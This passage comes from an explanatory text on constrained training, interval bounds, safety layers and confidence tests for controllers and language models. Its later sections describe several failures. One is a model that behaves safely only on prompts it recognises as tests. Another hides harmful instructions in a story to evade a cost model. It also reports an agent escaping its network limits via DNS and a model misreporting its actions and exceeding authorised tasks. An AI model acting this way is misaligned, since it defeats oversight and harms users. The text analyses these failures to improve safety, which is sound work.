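Under this condition, no task gets worse to first order, whatever its rank. The ranking determines which gradient the update follows most closely and which task the method drops if the closest permitted direction is zero. For example, if the higher-ranked of two tasks has gradient (1, 0) and the other has gradient (−1, 0), the closest permitted direction is zero, so the method drops the lower-ranked task and follows (1, 0). The safe gradient flow does not have this fallback.

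Qiu and colleagues add a random schedule. Before each update, the program draws a number N, considers only the N highest-ranked tasks, and follows the gradient of task N as closely as possible, so every level of the ranking is used over time. They find the direction with Dykstra's method, which projects onto one condition at a time and keeps track of earlier corrections. This took 0.93 milliseconds with three tasks, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general solver tested, but the speed advantage disappeared with about 100 tasks.

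The method was tested in a simulated two-dimensional world where an agent has to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table shows returns after a million training steps, averaged over ten runs. A return of zero for the obstacle means the agent received no collision penalty. LPA and LPPO are earlier methods for ranked tasks.

| Method | One goal: obstacle | One goal: goal | Two goals: obstacle | Two goals: higher-ranked goal | Two goals: lower-ranked goal |
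|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | −19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | −20 | 740 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG without the schedule | −12 | 704 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

In the one-goal task, only the full method avoided the obstacle, and it gave up a good deal of reward to do so. Without the schedule, the agent hit the obstacle in that task and favoured the wrong goal in the other, so the gradient projection alone was not enough to enforce the ranking. The method also has no term like αg that forces a violated requirement to improve at a given rate. The returns are for trained policies, so they do not show how often the agent crashed while learning.

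### Violations during training

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a multiplier method on three simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each, including a task where an agent collects apples while avoiding bombs. IPO ended with higher reward and lower cost than CPO on all three tasks. CPO learned faster but stopped improving once it met the constraint. After a search over its settings, the multiplier method eventually matched IPO on the apple task, but its performance varied widely during training.

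Mestres and colleagues tested RSGF-RL on two tasks. In the first, a simulated robot crosses a square floor plan to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In the second, a cart balances a pole while staying clear of a wall. RSGF-RL earned more reward than CPO on both. In the navigation task, its average cost either stayed within the limit throughout training or returned to it after an unsafe start. In the cart-pole task, the average cost of every method stayed within the limit. These averages cover five runs, so individual runs could still have exceeded the limit.

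The best results came from a version that reused old episodes and clipped their weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Without clipping, reusing old episodes in the navigation task was no better than using only new ones. Clipping makes the estimates less noisy but biased, so the safety theorem, which requires unbiased estimates, does not cover the clipped version. The convergence theorem does not cover the navigation runs either, because they used a fixed step size and 200 episodes per update, 100 of them new.

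Meeting the cost limit in these tasks also does little to rule out collisions. In the navigation task, each step inside an obstacle adds 0.99 to the cost, and each step in free space subtracts up to 0.01 (if the distance to an obstacle is negative in free space, as in the cart-pole task). The subtractions can total 0.32 over an episode, so the argument that converts expected cost into probability gives only an upper bound of 88% on the share of episodes with a collision. In the cart-pole task, a cart could spend five steps beyond the wall in every episode and still meet the limit if it stayed at the centre the rest of the time. The trained policies may be much safer than this, but Mestres and colleagues report average costs, not collision rates.

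Both tasks are also very small. The navigation policy has 800 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the policy Usmanova and colleagues trained with LB-SGD, and the robot is a point whose velocity the policy sets directly. Even so, learning to cross the floor took up to 150,000 episodes. At ten seconds each, that many episodes would take a real robot more than 17 days. Mestres and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

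## Specifications that must hold for every input

A limit on average cost did little to rule out collisions in the navigation task, and a robot's owner may want a rule with no exceptions. Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, with x between 0 and 1, and its controller commands a forward move of u(x) metres. The controller never commands a collision if

u(x) − x ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 1.

This is a separate constraint for each distance, so a network with finitely many parameters must satisfy infinitely many constraints. Mathematicians call such a problem semi-infinite.

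An average can't replace the rule, because safe cases offset unsafe ones, as they do for a chatbot's answers. If the controller commands a move of 0.5 m both at x = 0.2 and at x = 0.8, the constraint values are 0.3 and −0.3. Their average is zero, although the robot hits the wall in the first case. Averaging only the positive parts, as Peng and colleagues do, reveals the violation only if the data include x = 0.2. If the robot was never that close to a wall during training, the average stays at zero.

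### Sampled inputs and the search for the worst one

The simplest approach is to enforce the rule at a finite sample of inputs. This ensures that the rule holds between samples only if the constraint value cannot change too quickly. If it changes by at most 2 per metre and the sampled distances are 0.01 m apart, every distance is within 0.005 m of a sample, so a margin of 0.01 at the samples guarantees the rule everywhere. With one input, this takes about 100 samples. A robot moving in three dimensions has six inputs, three for position and three for velocity, and the same spacing takes about a trillion samples.

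There is no guarantee outside the sampled range. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks on 50 examples with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them on inputs from −2 to 2, where the output had to stay out of certain regions. The largest violation averaged 3.70 for networks trained with a penalty on violations and 3.16 for those trained without one.

A more demanding approach looks for the worst input during training. The rule becomes one constraint,

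max over x of g(x, θ) ≤ 0,

where g(x, θ) is the constraint value at input x. At each training step, the program holds the parameters fixed and changes x by gradient ascent to make g as large as possible, moving x back whenever it leaves the permitted range. It then updates the parameters to reduce the violation at the input it found.

The inner search maximizes a nonconvex function, so it can stop at a local maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A search with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found no slight change to an image of an eight that would make the network misread it, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network read a two. A gradient search can therefore prove that a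 network breaks the rule by finding a violation, but it can't prove that the network follows the rule.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes an upper bound on the constraint value that holds for every input in a region. It passes a range of values, instead of a single value, through each layer of the network.

Suppose the robot's controller is u(x) = max(0, x − 0.2), so the robot stops 0.2 m short of the wall. The constraint function is then a small network with two ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input:

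g(x) = max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x).

For distances from 0.1 to 0.5, the input range has centre 0.3 and radius 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Enter the units.** The centre passes through the weights and offsets like an ordinary input, which gives 0.1 and 0.3. The radius is multiplied by the absolute value of each weight. Both weights are 1, so it stays at 0.2, and the ranges are −0.1 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5.
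2. **Apply the ReLU.** The function never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the ends of each range. The first range becomes 0 to 0.3 and the second does not change.
3. **Combine the outputs.** The centres are now 0.15 and 0.3, and the radii are 0.15 and 0.2. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the new centre is 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15 and the new radius is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. The constraint value therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.2.

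If the upper end had been zero or below, it would have proved the rule for every distance in the range. An upper end of 0.2 does not prove it, although the controller is safe and the true values lie between −0.2 and −0.1. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent, allowing the first to behave as if the robot were 0.5 m from the wall while the second behaves as if it were 0.1 m away.

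Training that keeps this bound at or below zero would therefore be needlessly strict. If the controller stops a distance s short of the wall, the bound is 0.4 − s, so s would have to be at least 0.4 m, even though the rule lets the robot drive up to the wall. Splitting the region in half reduces the bound to 0.2 − s in each half, which is just enough to prove that the original controller is safe. With many inputs, however, the number of pieces grows as quickly as the number of samples in a grid.

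The bound has a usable gradient almost everywhere, and computing it requires no sampling within the region, so it could serve as the constraint function in any of the earlier methods. Gowal and colleagues instead used it in a weighted sum of the ordinary classification loss and a worst-case loss. Their rule was that no change of up to ε in any pixel may raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. They started training with the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually increased ε and the weight on the worst-case loss. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes this schedule as sensitive and slow to tune.

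Interval bounds are often loose for an arbitrary network, but training on them tends to produce networks for which they are tight. Gowal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with ε set to 8/255 of the full brightness range. The interval bound failed to prove a correct and stable prediction for 68.4% of test images, and a much slower exact method failed for 68.0%. One training pass through a dataset of digits took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with a gradient search.

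The loss of accuracy was much larger than the loss of speed. On downscaled ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes and an ε of 1/255, test error was 48.8% with ordinary training and 84.0% with interval training. The interval bound proved that the prediction was correct and stable for 6.1% of the images. The ordinary network did worse under attack, since a gradient search fooled it on every image. These 2018 results concern regions around particular test images, so they do not establish the rule for every possible photograph.

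### Correcting the output instead of the weights

A developer can also leave the weights unconstrained and add a final layer that makes it impossible for the output to break the rule. HardNet does this for rules that are linear in the output. If y is the output that the network proposes and the rule is a(x)·y ≤ b(x), the layer returns

y − a·max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖².

This is the same kind of projection that the safe gradient flow applies to a training step. The rule may depend on the input in any way, as long as a and b are known for each input. For the robot, a is 1 and b is x, so the layer returns the smaller of u(x) and x. A command of 0.5 m at a distance of 0.2 m becomes 0.2 m. If there are two outputs and the first must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5) to (4, 4).

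HardNet can also enforce lower and upper limits on several linear combinations of the output components. It moves each combination that breaks a limit exactly to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if y₁ may not exceed 0 and y₁ + y₂ may not exceed 1, the proposal (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The nearest permitted output is (0, 0), but finding the nearest one generally requires a numerical solver, whereas HardNet uses a formula. The formula works only if some output meets all the limits and the combinations are linearly independent, so there can't be more combinations than output components.

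Apart from rounding errors, the rule then holds for every input and every setting of the weights, even before training. Min and Azizan also prove that if a function obeys the rule and plain networks can approximate it to any accuracy, networks with the layer can too. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the combinations change continuously with the inputs.

However, the theorem does not show that training will find a good network, and the layer can make training harder. When the robot's proposed move is longer than x, the layer outputs x regardless, so the gradient at that input is zero. A controller that initially overshoots at every distance would learn nothing. With several outputs, the layer removes only part of the gradient.

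Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated wheeled robot that must avoid two elliptical obstacles. They used control barrier functions to turn this requirement into linear limits on the robot's commands. The first row of the table gives results for a conventional safety filter applied to a controller designed without regard to the obstacles. Costs and violations are averages over test runs.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Time to compute commands (ms) | Training (minutes) |
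|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter, no learning | 948 | 0 | 579 | – |
| Plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 255 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 | 370 |

HardNet had the lowest cost of the methods that never broke the rule. The penalty-trained controller had a lower cost but broke the rule, which requires more than avoiding contact. In the example that Min and Azizan plot, it still appears to miss the obstacles.

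It matters that the layer is present during training, because the network can then adapt to the layer's corrections. An earlier version of the work, Min, Sonar and Azizan (2024), *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, also tried adding the layer to a plain network after training. On a similar obstacle task, the average cost was 1,488, compared with 462 when the network trained with the layer in place.

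If the permitted outputs form a convex set that the formula does not cover, HardNet has to call a solver for every input. Min and colleagues tested this version on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that scores five possible manoeuvres under 17 constraints. HardNet violated none of the constraints but took about 9,400 microseconds, compared with 1.3 for a plain network. Min and colleagues also had to leave out some of the system's original safety properties because they were not convex.

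### Safety layers that know the dynamics

The robot in the first example moves exactly as far as its controller commands, so a limit on its position is also a limit on the controller's output. But a car's controller sets acceleration, which affects the gap to the car ahead only over time. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) uses control barrier functions to translate a limit on a quantity like this gap into limits on the controls.

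In their traffic example, the gap to the car ahead must be at least 1.8 seconds of travel at the car's own speed v. The slack is s = gap − 1.8v, and the condition on the acceleration a is

1.8a ≤ (v_ahead − v) + p·s.

They print the speed difference with the opposite sign, but the derivative of the gap is v_ahead − v. If the gap is 50 m and the car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 18 m/s, the slack is 14 m. With p = 0.5, the car may accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s². With p = 0.1, it must brake at at least 0.33 m/s².

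The number p plays the same role as α in the safe gradient flow, but the network computes it for each situation. The earlier layers output p and a preferred control, and the final layer solves a quadratic program to find the control closest to the preferred one that meets the condition. Training passes gradients through the solution, so it can adjust both p and the preferred control. In theory, any positive p that varies smoothly enough keeps the car safe.

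For this guarantee to hold, the developer must know the equations of motion, the controls must enter them linearly, and the safety function must be differentiable. The quadratic program must also have a solution, and it may not have one if the car cannot brake hard enough. The theorem applies to continuous time, but the program updates the controls at intervals. Xiao and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimal controller that keeps the car right at the 1.8-second limit, and found that the gap could fall slightly below it between updates. All ten networks that imitated a more cautious controller stayed within the limit.

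BarrierNet took less than 0.01 seconds to compute a control, compared with 30 seconds for the optimal controller. In a navigation test, it also avoided obstacles larger than the one it had trained with, while a plain network drove into them. A safety filter with a fixed p avoided them too but took a wider detour. However, the developer has to set BarrierNet's number of constraints before training, although the number of nearby cars or obstacles can change.

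### Permitted outputs in separate pieces

When an obstacle is straight ahead, a car may be able to pass it by steering at least 10 degrees to the left or at least 10 degrees to the right. The permitted outputs then form two separate ranges, and steering straight, halfway between them, causes a crash. HardNet cannot express this rule because it requires the permitted outputs to form a convex set.

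*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, June 2026) handles rules that permit any output in at least one of several polyhedra, which are sets with flat sides. A base network proposes an output, which is left unchanged if it already lies in one of the polyhedra. Otherwise, a second network predicts how far the proposal is from each polyhedron, and a solver moves it to the nearest point of the polyhedron predicted to be closest. The program skips any polyhedron that is empty for the current input. If the second network predicts badly, the output may move further than necessary, but it still obeys the rule. The guarantee requires only that at least one polyhedron is not empty.

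An experiment compared ShardNet with network repair on a double integrator, a standard test system in which the controller sets the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The point's position and velocity had to stay within a safe region formed by joining two polyhedra. The controller had to imitate a simple formula for the acceleration, and the loss measured how far its output was from the formula's.

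Ordinary training reached a loss of 8 × 10⁻⁶ but left many violations. Network repair, which alternates between searching the trained controller for violations and training it further, removed them but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet obeyed the rule from the start and reached a loss of 0.3. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the formula breaks the rule at some states and no safe controller could imitate it exactly. The comparison also favours ShardNet somewhat, since the repaired controller had only three hidden units, while ShardNet added a second network and a solver to a controller of the same size.

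Repair has a more basic weakness, which Chung and Kousik call the "whac-a-mole" problem. Fixing known violations can create new ones elsewhere, so the process may never finish. They still needed repair for a harder version of the task, in which the safe region itself came from a trained network. An existing repair method used interval bounds to look for errors in this network and treated every possible violation as real, which made the safe region needlessly small. Chung and Kousik checked each possible violation exactly before changing the network, and the resulting region was about three times as large.

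With the two repaired regions, all 3,000 test runs of ShardNet stayed safe for ten steps. With the unrepaired region, 0.67% of runs broke the safety limit, and 0.17%, possibly including some of the same runs, reached a state from which no permitted control existed. A real system would need a backup controller for such cases. The solver also makes ShardNet slow, and Chung and Kousik have so far tested it only on systems with a few variables.

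### Choosing between a guaranteed layer and constrained training

A guaranteed layer is the better choice when the developer can write down the permitted outputs for each input, knows that there is always at least one, and can compute the correction quickly enough. Limits on a motor's force or a car's acceleration often meet these conditions. The developer can then use any ordinary optimiser, because every intermediate model satisfies the specification whatever its weights are. The developer also has no multiplier to tune, and noisy gradients can affect performance without causing violations.

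Constrained training is still necessary when the limit concerns many outputs together. A bank cannot tell from one applicant's result whether its acceptance rates are equal across groups, so correcting a single output cannot enforce that limit. Constrained training is also necessary when the developer does not know how outputs lead to harm, such as when a robot has to learn the dynamics of its environment by trial and error.

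Some rules for language models concern only the form of the text, and a program can guarantee that every output obeys them. It can set the probability of each word on a banned list to zero, or restrict each next word so that the answer remains valid computer code. A rule such as "Never help anyone make a poison" concerns the text's meaning, and nobody can write down the set of answers that obey it. The same instructions can appear in countless wordings, and a sentence that is harmless in a chemistry lesson may supply the missing step in another conversation. Whether an answer causes harm can also depend on what the reader does with it later.

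Interval bounds have similar problems with language models. They suit inputs that form a simple box, such as small changes to an image's pixels, but the different ways to phrase a dangerous request do not form one. Because a model generates each word of its answer from the words before it, the bounds would also quickly become too wide to be useful. Even a tight bound would only limit a cost model's score, which can be low for a harmful answer.

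## Whether a constraint met in training makes the deployed system safe

If a cost model gives harmful answers low scores, the constraint g ≤ 0 can hold throughout training while users still come to harm. To infer from g ≤ 0 that a deployed system is safe, a developer has to assume that the scores are accurate, that the constraint also holds on new examples, that training has not steered the model towards harms the score doesn't measure, and that the system and its users do not change much after training.

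### From training examples to new ones

A model can overfit a constraint just as it can overfit a loss. It meets the limit by adapting to the training examples, then exceeds it on examples it has not seen. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, measured this gap and tested a remedy. They split the training data in two, updating the model on one half and the multipliers on the other. If the model satisfies the limit only on the half it was trained on, the limit is still violated on the other half, so the multiplier keeps rising.

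The model can adapt to the second half only through the multipliers, so the number of constraints matters and the size of the network does not. For one version of the method, Cotter and colleagues prove that each constraint's average over the N examples in the second half is, with probability 1 − δ, within

√((m·ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ))/(2N))

of its true value. Here m is the number of constraints, ε is the error allowed in the optimisation, no loss exceeds 1 in size, and each constraint value varies over a range of at most 1. With one constraint, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the error is at most 0.023. That is more than twice the chatbot's whole limit of 0.01, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 5.3 million examples. The proof also assumes a procedure that nearly minimises a nonconvex function.

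The experiments used a simpler algorithm without this guarantee. The table gives results on test data, averaged over 100 runs. A violation is the largest constraint value, so a negative number means every constraint held.

| Task | Violation, no constraints | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
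| Matching business listings | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

On the reoffending task, training on shared data satisfied every constraint by a small margin, but the violation on new people was 0.038, barely lower than without constraints. Using half the data to train the model and the other half to set the multipliers nearly closed this gap between training data and new people. It also raised the error by 2.5 percentage points, as expected when the model learns from half as many examples. Splitting the data made no difference for business listings, where the constraints were still violated by 0.040 on the half that set the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues chose larger networks than the income and reoffending tasks needed because such networks overfit.

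### A safety test with a confidence bound

Training consults the second half of the data at every multiplier update, so those examples cannot also serve as an independent final check. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, keep some data aside for a single test. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

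P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from the random data D. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of possible datasets lead the algorithm to return a model that exceeds its limit. This is a statement about the algorithm and says nothing about what share of a model's answers are harmful.

A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data, then uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the constraint function. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero and otherwise reports "no solution found". In that case, the developer can keep the old system or collect more data.

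Suppose the chatbot's average harm score on n held-out prompts is 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The bound based on Student's t-test is

average + t × (standard deviation)/√n,

where t is about 1.645 for 95% confidence and a large sample. With 2,500 prompts the bound is 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.06/50 = 0.00997, so the model just passes a limit of 0.01. With 1,000 prompts it is 0.0111, and the same model fails.

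The t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare. If the limit is one harmful answer in 10,000 and a model's true rate is twice that, 61% of tests with 2,500 prompts will find no harmful answers. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the bound is zero and the unsafe model passes, although the test is supposed to pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume a normal distribution and requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, but with it the chatbot with an average of 0.008 would need about 374,000 prompts to pass. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on approximations like the t-test's "quasi-Seldonian".

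In one experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the existing policy did. Across 200 trials it never returned a policy that violated this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

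The guarantee weakens if the developer keeps testing new candidates until one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Testing each at a confidence level of 99.5% keeps that chance below 5%, but takes more prompts. Reusing the same test data is worse, because the developer's choices begin to fit that data.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the approach to language models with up to three billion parameters. Their method, HC-RLHF, resembles Safe RLHF but trains against a stricter limit, so that the candidate is likely to pass the test:

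average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the constraint level. With their settings, a confidence level of 90%, a test set of 4,000 prompts and batches of, say, 64 answers, K is about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average must then be 3.4 below τ.

In 30 trials with a limit of zero, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded it. Thirty successes in independent trials would only just establish a failure rate below the permitted 10%, and these trials were not fully independent because they drew repeatedly on the same data. In one run at each of the limits 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF's extra margin during training may explain this difference, and a Safe RLHF run that aimed a few points below the limit might have done as well.

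### Errors in the score

A held-out test that uses the same cost model as training cannot detect that model's mistakes. The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this problem, called over-optimisation, from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on training data but worse on new data. Over-optimisation raises the score on new data too, but the score no longer tracks what people want. For example, a chatbot may learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the score.

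The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger one. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when the program generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score from the imperfect model.

The results of Chittepu and colleagues hint at the same effect. On prompts where both Llama models answered safely, the reward model used in training scored HC-RLHF above Safe RLHF 70% of the time. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap may have arisen because training exploited the reward model, but the prompts differed and 100 is a small sample. Han's experiment is more direct evidence that the scores matter, since correcting them reduced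 harmful help under the same kind of limits.

Constrained training can exploit errors in the cost model. The cost model's score is C = H + e, where H is the true harm and e is the error. The gradient of C is ∇H + ∇e, so a training step can lower the score by reducing harm or by making the error more negative. A larger multiplier strengthens both effects equally. An advantage of a limit is that the pressure to lower the score stops once the trained model is well inside it, unlike the pressure to raise a reward. However, when harm and helpfulness conflict, the model with the highest reward usually sits at the edge of the feasible set, with no slack to absorb an error, and the reward favours models whose harm the score understates.

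Suppose training considers 1,000 possible models whose true average harm is 0.015, above the limit of 0.01, and the error in the harm score has a standard deviation of 0.002 across them. About six will appear to meet the limit. A model picked at random would be misjudged only 0.6% of the time, but if these 1,000 models are also the most helpful, training will select one of the six. Lowering the limit to 0.006 to add a margin would let through only about three in a million. That is ample when training considers 1,000 models but too little when it considers a million, so the margin has to grow as training searches harder.

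HC-RLHF has a further measurement problem because its guarantee holds for a threshold that has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which set the boundary between the two at zero. Chittepu and colleagues used only comparisons, which determine the differences between costs but not their level. Adding 5 to every cost would leave every predicted comparison unchanged but could make a model that passes at τ = 0 fail.

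### What counts as harm

Even a perfectly accurate score depends on how harm is defined. Harm is easiest to measure when people judge it from the text, as when crowdworkers check an answer against 14 categories of risk, because this requires only the prompt, the answer and a reader. But readers don't see the consequences of an answer, so they may approve confident medical advice that contains a subtle mistake.

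A definition based on outcomes would count injuries, losses or other bad events after people use the system. For insulin doses, a simulator can generate these outcomes. For a chatbot, the developer would have to follow up with users, and serious outcomes may appear months after training ends. Some of those events would have happened without the chatbot, so a raw count overstates the harm it caused.

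The diabetes constraint deals with this by comparing averages under the new policy and the existing one. This comparison needs data on both policies and can hide harm to individuals. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an episode of low blood sugar under the existing policy and 6 do under the new one. The new policy may have prevented four episodes and caused none, or it may have prevented seven and caused three in patients who would not otherwise have had one.

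Under a counterfactual definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the second policy harms three people and the first harms nobody. But no one can observe the same patient on the same day under both policies. A randomised trial would reveal the rates of 10% and 6%, which are compatible with any number of harmed patients from zero to six. To narrow that range, the developer needs a causal model of how each patient responds, or a simulator that can replay the same day with a different dose.

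Counterfactual harm also depends on what a system is compared with. If a chatbot repeats dangerous instructions that the user would have found in a library anyway, it causes little counterfactual harm, although a crowdworker would rightly mark the answer as unsafe. It causes none compared with a previous model that gave the same answer. A developer who sets limits on harm relative to earlier versions can therefore keep meeting them while the harm relative to having no chatbot remains high.

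### Harms that the constraint does not name

A common argument in AI safety is that when a constraint blocks one harmful option, a capable optimiser will move to the nearest harmful option that the constraint does not cover. Suppose the most helpful answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 10, and the cost model labels it harmful. The same instructions woven into a short story have a reward of 9.5, but the cost model does not label them harmful. A considerate refusal has a reward of 6. Training without a constraint favours the direct answer. Adding the constraint shifts training towards the story, which lowers the reward by 0.5 without preventing any harm.

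The argument holds only if the constraint fails to exclude some harmful option, that option scores higher than the safe alternatives, and training can find it. More capable models make the last condition easier to meet, because they can produce strategies that nobody thought to include in the training data for the cost model. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Their earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), also states that no one can generally guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur.

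An incident in September 2026 shows how the pattern can arise outside a loss function. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an internal OpenAI research agent that was supposed to train offline exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The barrier restricted the agent's network rather than its training, but it too blocked the routes its designers had anticipated.

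One response is to broaden the constraint. A cost model trained on many disguised requests may recognise a harmful request presented as a story, and an agent can be limited to a list of permitted actions. Broader constraints can make the system less useful, since a rule broad enough to block every disguised recipe for a dangerous chemical will also block chemistry lessons. A list of permitted actions also protects only if none of those actions, such as looking up a domain name, has a harmful use.

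Another reply is that training does not search every possible answer, and the usual KL penalty discourages strategies the reference model rarely uses. Suppose the constraint has already ruled out the direct answer, and the reference model writes the story with probability one in a billion and otherwise almost always refuses. Under the formula for the best model, a KL weight β of 0.1 makes the story practically certain, while a weight of 0.2 limits it to about 4% of answers. A strong penalty therefore helps against rare evasions, but it also holds back new and useful behaviour and does nothing about evasions the reference model already produces often.

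Margins help when the score is slightly wrong, but a margin of 2 changes nothing if the cost model rates the story at −5 when its proper cost is 4. Limits that allow for the cost model's uncertainty can do better. A developer could train five cost models and require the average of their scores plus one standard deviation to be at most zero. If they rate the story at −4, −3, −5, 6 and −4, the average of −2 would pass, but adding the standard deviation of 4.5 gives 2.5 and the story fails. This works only if at least one model detects the problem, and models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. HC-RLHF's added term does not account for this uncertainty, because it measures how costs vary between answers, not how much different cost models' scores vary for the same answer.

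A model that can recognise a test poses a harder problem. Suppose it identifies 90% of test prompts and answers them safely, but gives harmful answers to 5% of all other prompts. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 0.5%, while the rate among real users is 5%. Adding test prompts of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.5% rate more precise. Constrained training cannot distinguish this model from one that gives harmful answers to 0.5% of all prompts, because g has the same value for both. Tests are harder to recognise if they resemble real use more closely or replay real conversations. Monitoring after release measures the rate among real users, but only once they are exposed to the harmful answers.

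### Changes after the check

The proofs for HC-RLHF assume that the prompts a deployed model receives come from the same distribution as those in training. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose 1% of prompts are risky, and the model answers 80% of those harmfully and all other prompts harmlessly. Its average harm per prompt is 0.008, within the limit of 0.01. If risky prompts rise to 3%, the average rises to 0.024, although the model has not changed.

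A developer can plan for moderate shifts in how often each prompt occurs. If no prompt becomes more than three times as common as it was in training and harm scores are never negative, average harm can at most triple. Keeping average harm within 0.0033 in training then keeps it below 0.01 in use. This calculation does not cover prompts that never occurred in training, such as those from users in a new language or profession, because no finite factor limits their increase.

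Later fine-tuning can undo safety training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a short run on harmful examples was enough, so a test result from before fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the model behaves afterwards. New tools change the effects an answer can have. A chatbot can only print a command to delete files, but an agent with access to the computer can run it. The cost model may give the command the same score in both cases if its training data didn't include the tool.

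Developers can respond to some of these changes by adjusting limits applied while a model generates its answer. With the method of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, for example, a developer could tighten the limit without retraining. But the method still depends on a cost model, and anyone who generates answers without the added step removes the limit.

### Release tests

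On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports did not name.

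A release test has two advantages over a constraint in training. It measures the finished model, so the developer can use human testers, long tasks with tools and other checks that would be too slow to run at every training step. It can also use measures that training never optimised against. This matters for cases like Astra's inaccurate reports, because a cost model that reads only the agent's own account of its work would score a false account as safe.

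Outsiders can also test models they did not train. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, was more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A Seldonian algorithm certifies only the models it returns, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else's algorithm trained.

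But a release test only accepts or rejects a model. When Astra failed, OpenAI had already paid for its training and still had to fix it. According to Mint, Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and behind its failure was a trade-off between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A developer could treat this as a constrained problem and train the model to be as persistent as possible while keeping its rate of unauthorised actions within a limit, instead of discovering after training that the balance was wrong. This would require a reliable way to detect unauthorised actions during training. The news reports do not say whether OpenAI used such a constraint, so the case is not evidence that one would have worked or that one failed.

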